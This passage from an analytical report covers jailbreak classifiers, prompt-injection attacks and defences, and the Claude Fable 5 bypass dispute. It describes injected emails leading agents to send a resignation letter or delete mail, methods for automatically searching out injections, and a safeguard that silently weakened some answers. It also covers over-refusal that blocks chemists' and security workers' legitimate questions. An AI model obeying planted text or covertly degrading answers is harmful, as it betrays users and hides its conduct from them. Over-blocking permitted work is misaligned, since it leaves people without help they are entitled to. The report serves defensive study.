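Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated *a*, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

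The probe scores an answer as it is being written, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful, an ordinary training method would teach the probe to give the shared opening a score of about 50%. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, which lets it score the opening as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual word does not trigger a flag.

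In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe uses almost no compute, the arithmetic above gives about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. The researchers also report an eightfold reduction.

The combination also catches more attacks. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Defence in depth needs layers that make different errors, and reading activations therefore seems to be one way to get them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible, but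 the published tests of the probe alone used a fixed set of old attacks.

### What the second generation achieved

The table compares the final system with the versions that led to it. A "high-risk flaw" is a technique that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail the unrestricted model gives. The first row describes a later implementation of the 2025 design.

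| System | Computing cost of the classifiers | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computation. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with the 23.7% it reported in 2025.

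The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that of the later first-generation system in the table, but higher than the rates of both intermediate systems. Anthropic announced a larger drop of 87% by comparing 0.05% with the earlier rate of 0.38%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, during which the classifiers ran in the background.

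Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. None found a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions. The flaw rate was the lowest of the four systems, but it is based on a single flaw. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 flaws, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed four of the eight questions and the rewards between campaigns. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the final system is several times harder to break.

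The two-stage cascade gives another reason for caution. Participants in its bounty found no universal jailbreak either, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. (The classifiers involved in the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 descend from this work.)

### Narrow coverage

The classifiers cover very few of the ways people might misuse Claude. According to Anthropic, the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 are not meant to address harms outside CBRN, non-universal jailbreaks, or requests for single facts that are easy to find. They would not help someone in distress or a woman whose photograph a stranger wants to alter. Anthropic also accepts that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a few answers.

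The narrow scope helps keep refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied their revised method to the prototype's broader CBRN list, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. For chemical weapons alone, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A filter for every kind of harm would probably block many more harmless requests, so the narrow design seems reasonable for the gravest risks. But a good result on weapons questions does not show that Claude is safe in general.

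### A developer grading its own system

Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, set the pass marks and published the results. Claude itself graded the answers in the public challenge and sometimes refused to grade them. Anthropic calculated that correcting this would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat the attacks.

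Government testers provide a better check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had unprotected versions of Claude, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They found several weaknesses before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of fixing the individual fault.

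The UK's AI Security Institute has confirmed that it works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find flaws in their safeguards. However, the collaboration is voluntary, and the details come from Anthropic, which decides what to disclose. Anthropic has still published unfavorable results, including the February jailbreak and the experts' success against the cascade. Tests that compare several companies' safeguards, such as FAR.AI's, rely less on Anthropic's disclosures.

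### The burden on researchers

People who work on related subjects are the most likely to trigger these classifiers by mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 chemical-weapons version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

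This burden may not show up in an average over all traffic. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million messages produce 500 refusals. If 1,000 of the million messages came from chemists and biologists, and half the refusals fell on them, the system would block a quarter of their messages while the average stayed at 0.05%. The newer design may not have solved the problem, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

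Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers if they have a legitimate need. It manually reviews each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. A large pharmaceutical company can probably meet these conditions, but a student or a small laboratory may find it difficult. The exemptions also create a risk, because an attacker who stole an exempt account would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for such stolen credentials on black markets.

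## Hidden instructions in mail and browser assistants

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect users seeking prohibited information. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider instead targets the user by planting instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. The instruction can be as ordinary as "forward this message", which a filter for weapons, hate or self-harm would not flag.

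Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace the weakness to the way models take in text. When someone asks Google's Gemini to summarise the latest email, the application puts the request, the email and the earlier conversation into a single stream. The request is an instruction and the email is only data, but current models do not separate the two reliably. In simplified form, the model's output is:

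*y* = *M*(*u* + *d* + *a*)

Here *M* is the model, *u* is the user's request, *d* is private information in the conversation, and *a* is the attacker's planted text. The attack succeeds if the model's output *y* contains a tool call that carries *d* to the attacker. Since the attacker can't see *d* in advance, the planted text has to work across many possible conversations.

Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry planted instructions, and that an attacker can hide such text from the user, for instance by making it white on a white background. An assistant that reads the instructions might leak data or take an action the user never wanted, such as sending phishing links to colleagues from the user's account. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact of this kind. An injection that only changes the wording of a summary would not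 usually qualify.

Willison (2025) says that a system can leak private data only if it can access that data, read untrusted text and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak, but a mail assistant normally needs all three to do its job.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An outsider could get Copilot to send out private information by emailing an employee once, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the data at risk included chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations, and Copilot's default settings left most organisations exposed.

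Copilot already had a classifier meant to catch prompt injections and rules that removed suspicious links and images from its answers. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack got past all of them. The researchers had looked for a route through the whole chain, so the layers did not fail independently.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim Security knew of no evidence that anyone had used it. The public vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists exploitation as "none".

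Aim Security called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison considered it an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. His description is more worrying for deployers, because it means the defences Microsoft had built against a known type of attack failed.

### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft published an account of its defences in July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

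| Purpose | Defence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model from obeying planted text | System prompts; Spotlighting | Probabilistic |
| Detect planted text | Prompt Shields, a classifier | Probabilistic |
| Limit the damage | Restricted permissions; blocks on known ways of leaking data | Deterministic |
| Let the user decide | Approval before a specific action | Depends on the user |

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The application can put random symbols around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it. The system prompt then tells the model to ignore any instructions in the marked text. The model can still follow them by mistake, so Microsoft classes the method as probabilistic.

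Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known injections in several languages to scan the text for attacks. It has also developed TaskTracker, which examines the model's activations for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task, much as Anthropic's probes look for harmful content.

Microsoft held a public contest called LLMail-Inject to collect attacks from people who adapt to defences. More than 800 people took part, and the company released the resulting dataset of over 370,000 prompts. Microsoft's account of the defence layers does not include how often each one fails.

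Deterministic blocks have gaps too, because their guarantee covers only the leak routes that their designers thought of. After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through images in its answers, Microsoft closed that route and looked for similar ones. EchoLeak then got around the rules on images and links.

### Google's automated attacks

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind built programs to search for injections, because people could not write injections fast enough to keep up with new versions of Gemini. The programs tested each injection in invented conversations that contained a passport number, a social security number or a password-reset token. Gemini then retrieved an email or calendar entry containing the injection. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini called the function the attacker wanted and included the correct secret in the call.

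The researchers report results for three search methods:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target was to comply.
- Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise the chance of success.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** sees only the target's responses, and keeps working on the injections whose responses come closest to the desired function call.

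In every setting, at least one method found an injection that worked in over 70% of the test conversations with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences. Producing a highly successful injection cost less than $10. The public version of Gemini has further guardrails around the model, so these rates do not measure the risk to its users.

The researchers then tested eight defences in one scenario, the theft of a passport number through a calendar entry. They began with injections developed against the undefended model. Three of the four defences that changed the prompt, including Spotlighting, helped only slightly. The classifiers had middling results. One filter looked for improbable sequences of words. The researchers set it to flag 1% of harmless texts, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. That false alarm rate would also be a nuisance, since an assistant that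 read 200 harmless pages and emails a day would raise two false alarms.

The most effective change to the prompt was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information.

Next, the researchers let the programs adapt to each defence. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the old one in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight the old attack did better, possibly because the defence gave the search program confusing feedback without removing the weakness. A defender therefore needs to run both kinds of test. (FAR.AI's comparison of four models' safeguards deals with adaptive attacks on jailbreak defences.)

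### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks. For Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers used programs to generate thousands of successful injections, then paired them with answers that completed the user's task and ignored the planted text. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. They noticed no loss of general ability.

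The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best injection stole a passport number. The search for the best injection was run separately against each model.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0, email | Gemini 2.5, email | Gemini 2.0, calendar | Gemini 2.5, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

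On average the success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Most of the improvement was against Beam Search, whose random fragments look nothing like normal text. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function. The 94.6% for TAP suggests that Gemini's training on email did not fully carry over to the calendar, although it stopped Beam Search in both settings.

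On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had not tested it with new attacks.

They also combined the training with the warning. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. Since training alone left the rate at 94.6%, most of the protection in this setting came from the added warning. The warning would also hinder a user who wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers suspect it may work less well against multi-step attacks, which they did not test.

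Deployers also can't expect more capable models to solve the problem. Google tested successive versions of Gemini starting in early 2024 and found that better instruction-following sometimes made a model easier to attack.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported in October that people on social media were already sharing successful prompt injections against it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes how the company looks for such attacks itself.

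OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker sends an injection to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond. The attacker then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

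In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. Other attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new kind of successful injection, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and checks whether monitoring or other safeguards also need to change. OpenAI had already released one agent retrained this way to all Atlas users when it published the post. The attacker then targets the new version. OpenAI can also add techniques it observes in real attacks to this process, so red teaming continues for as long as the product is in use.

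The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compares it to scams aimed at people.

Anthropic has a similar cycle for its browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, and adds each successful attack to a library it uses to train later models and safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems. OpenAI's experience a month later suggests that an automated attacker can still find attacks people miss, which is a good reason to use both.

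### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI, but they come from several different tests. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, covers 123 test cases in 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for confirmation less often, so the results provide little evidence of how much confirmation would have helped.

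A smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, succeeded 35.7% of the time before the new safeguards and 0% after. That result alone would give a very different impression of the product.

By November, Anthropic was using an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which Anthropic rounded to 1%. The rate was 7.6% with the original safeguards, so the newer safeguards accounted for most of the improvement. The drop from 11.2% in August to 1.4% in November does not measure progress, because both the attacks and the product had changed.

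Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in 2026, attacks in the original evaluation succeeded 0% of the time against three newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced the evaluation with one using stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
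| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (those of November 2025) |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that safeguards that stopped more than four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks in the 2025 test made almost no difference against the stronger attacks. The tests also differed in how Anthropic ran the model and graded the answers, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 1.4% and 16.7%.

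According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. This new 0% rate may not last either. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

Attack success rates also vary with the assistant's task. Anthropic's safety guide for its browser extension gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, based on an internal test with known techniques. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 2.09% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, also with safeguards. The most relevant test for a deployer is the one closest to its own product, with the same safeguards switched on.

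### What 1% means after 100 attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

At the unrounded rate of 1.4%, it would be 76%. But real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is again 1%, but repeating the attack in the same scenario doesn't improve the attacker's chances. Published results lie between these extremes.

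| Model and test | One attempt | Measured over repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

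Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the last two rows from Anthropic's system card.

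The formula overestimates the rate every time, and by the most over long series of attempts. Persistence still helps the attacker a great deal. An attack on Opus 5 was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts as on the first.

The same system card reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Anthropic, which published it, but the differences are large.

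An attacker can also send one injection to many people instead of trying one person many times. If 100,000 assistants read the same email and 1% of them obey it, about 1,000 users are affected. That average holds whether or not the assistants' responses are independent of one another. The risk of such mass attacks explains why Google measured whether an injection worked across many conversations.

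### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

A classifier has to recognise an attack, and attackers can keep changing the wording, but limits on what the assistant can do apply regardless of the wording. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Such limits also help when an agent exceeds its task without any planted instruction, as happened in OpenAI tests that needed their own safeguards.

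**Least privilege** means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need permission to send any. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends it for any task that doesn't need a login. Anthropic lets users withdraw Claude's access to individual sites, and in the 2025 pilot it blocked whole categories, such as financial services. These restrictions make the assistant somewhat less useful. For example, keeping the agent logged out prevents it from leaking the user's email but also from answering it.

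**User confirmation** requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. This works well if the user reads the draft. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a prompt that asks programmers whether they trust a project before an AI coding tool works on it. Gal Weizman of Forever Security said that the tools were unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". People will probably pay more attention to a confirmation that shows the recipient and contents and appears only before a payment or an outgoing email than to one that appears at every step.

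Anthropic has since moved away from frequent confirmations. Claude in Chrome can now approve its own actions if a classifier rates them as safe and consistent with the user's original request. Comparing the action with the request makes sense because forwarding a mailbox is suspicious after a request for a summary, however innocent the planted text looks. But the check is still probabilistic, and Anthropic's safety guide says the classifier's input can include the latest screenshot, so text from a hostile page may reach it too. Users can turn off automatic approval.

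**Separating instructions from data** addresses the cause of the problem. Shi and colleagues recommend supplementing model training with system-level designs such as CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. CaMeL treats the model as untrusted and is meant to defeat prompt injection through the design of the system around it. Microsoft's FIDES has the same purpose and borrows from information-flow control, an established security technique that restricts where data from a given source may go.

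The invoice request from the first section shows how such a separation could work. Before opening the invoice, the system sets the steps using only the employee's request: find the invoice, extract the total, write a summary, and email it to the named colleague. The component that reads the invoice can return a total but cannot call tools or add steps, and ordinary code takes the recipient from the employee's request. If the invoice contains an instruction to email someone else, the system cannot carry it out.

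The guarantee covers the steps and the recipient but not the truth of the contents, so a forged invoice could still put a false total into the summary. The design also rules out some legitimate tasks. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the steps have to come from the email, so a strict system must refuse or ask the user to approve each step. A browser agent that decides its next step from each page it opens would lose many more tasks than a mail summariser.

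That drawback helps explain why the companies emphasise different defences. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and it relies heavily on repeated attack and retraining. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but accepts that they will not suit every system. Microsoft's preference seems right for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, because one successful attack can do lasting harm and an attacker can try many times. A well-tested classifier may be enough for reading and summarising public pages, where there is little to steal.

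## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it for every user three days later. The US government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked but disagreed with the government about how dangerous it was. The industry had no agreed way to measure the danger.

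### One model under two names

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released the first of them in April, but only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

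In June Anthropic released a newer model of this class in two forms. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5, for the public, was the same model with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

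An attacker whose request is flagged can get only what Opus 4.8, the weaker model, will provide, so the fallback is only as safe as that model. Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so a biologist paying for Fable 5 would have received most of their answers from Opus 4.8.

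Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the models through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. With a month of records, investigators can look for attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss. They can also search for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. But these investigations happen after the model has answered, and customers with confidential data have to trust Anthropic to protect it. The company acknowledged that the rule had significant drawbacks for its dealings with customers.

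### The tests before release

An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Internal teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations also tested the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. They found no universal jailbreak either, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

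The bounty alone is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, participants found one clear universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours. If discoveries occurred randomly at that rate, a 1,000-hour test would have about a 75% chance of finding none. Hours in different tests are not equivalent, though, because the systems, questions and participants' skills differ. The UK institute's partial success is more informative, because it suggests that an expert team with more time might have fully succeeded.

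Other tests were narrower. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

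These tests concentrated on clearly harmful requests and on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said the bypass that led to the suspension involved neither. At launch, it had written that probably no one can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

### Limits that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened the model's answer, without telling the user, when it detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic.

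One argument for hiding such a limit is that attackers can learn from a visible notice that a disguise has failed. Feedback of that kind helped participants in the 2025 challenge. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid accelerating the actors most willing to break its terms. But users flagged by mistake can't report an error they can't see, and may build something on the bad answer. Researchers comparing models could also mistake the weakened answers for Fable 5's real ability.

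The critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said Anthropic had taken away his access to a working tool in an underhand way. By 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told *Fortune*, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

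### The order of 12 June

On Friday, 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

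Anthropic published its objections the same day. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

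The government's side is less well documented. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had imposed the restrictions "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less than cooperative about fixing the problem. He thought Anthropic had put the consumer model ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* also describes three phone calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was not a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails.

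Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. This is probably true, since no developer claims to have a model without such weaknesses. But the government may still have been right to act on this one, because officials who had just heard about a bypass could not immediately know how broad it was. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based in statute.

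By the following week, the two sides were discussing how to judge future cases. *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reports that they wanted common benchmarks for how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposes and what practical consequences it has.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained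 restricted to approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with other models. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the single exploit demonstration. If so, attackers who used the bypass gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from other models.

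The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic did not explain how it gave the other models the task, which matters because spotting a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. The results also cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they do not rule out using the bypass to find harder ones. To settle that, a tester would have to apply the same technique to code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether the classifiers still let the answers through. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but gives no results from such a test.

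Anthropic described Amazon's report without publishing the prompts or naming the vulnerabilities, so other researchers could not repeat the comparison from its account. Amazon and the government had the evidence, as did the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but that opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole, not whether this bypass was harmless.

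Other claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 around its launch remain disputed for the same reason. On 12 June Anthropic said the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it had produced either entirely benign answers or minor findings with no uplift specific to Mythos. Anthropic may well be right, but it was assessing attacks on its own product.

Independent tests can assess the model more broadly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 in July. Gray Swan (2026) began publishing self-funded tests in December, but by then it was testing a successor, Fable 5.2. Neither effort establishes what Amazon's technique could have done in June.

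On 12 June, Anthropic was still unsure what the government had seen and could only say which report it believed was behind the order. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites the shutdown in arguing that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report what they find. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

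### The safety margin

Much of the dispute arises because Anthropic blocks requests it does not consider dangerous. In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender can send the same request, and the classifier cannot identify the sender. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked but low-risk requests the safety margin, which it made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

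In July Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers use. "Dual use" refers to work that helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
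| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; repairing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow; blocks are probably errors |

To illustrate the margin's effect with made-up numbers, suppose that out of a million requests, 20,000 get a harm score between 0.2 and 0.5, and 20 of those are really harmful. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops the 20 but also diverts 19,980 harmless requests, or 999 for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request could do and what happens to the harmless ones. Refusing them all would be hard to defend for most subjects. With a fallback, most of those users still get a decent answer, which is why Anthropic could set such a wide margin.

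Users noticed the safeguards anyway. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

An attacker who gets past the classifier may reach only the requests inside the margin, which Anthropic blocks out of caution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets a particular dangerous answer, and from a universal one. It classified Amazon's bypass and all the other reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor.

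This distinction is reasonable, and it implies that a wider margin will produce more reports of harmless bypasses. It is also awkward for the company, because an outsider who gets an answer the classifiers are supposed to block sees a safeguard fail and has only the developer's word that the failure was not dangerous.

### Two changes to the classifiers

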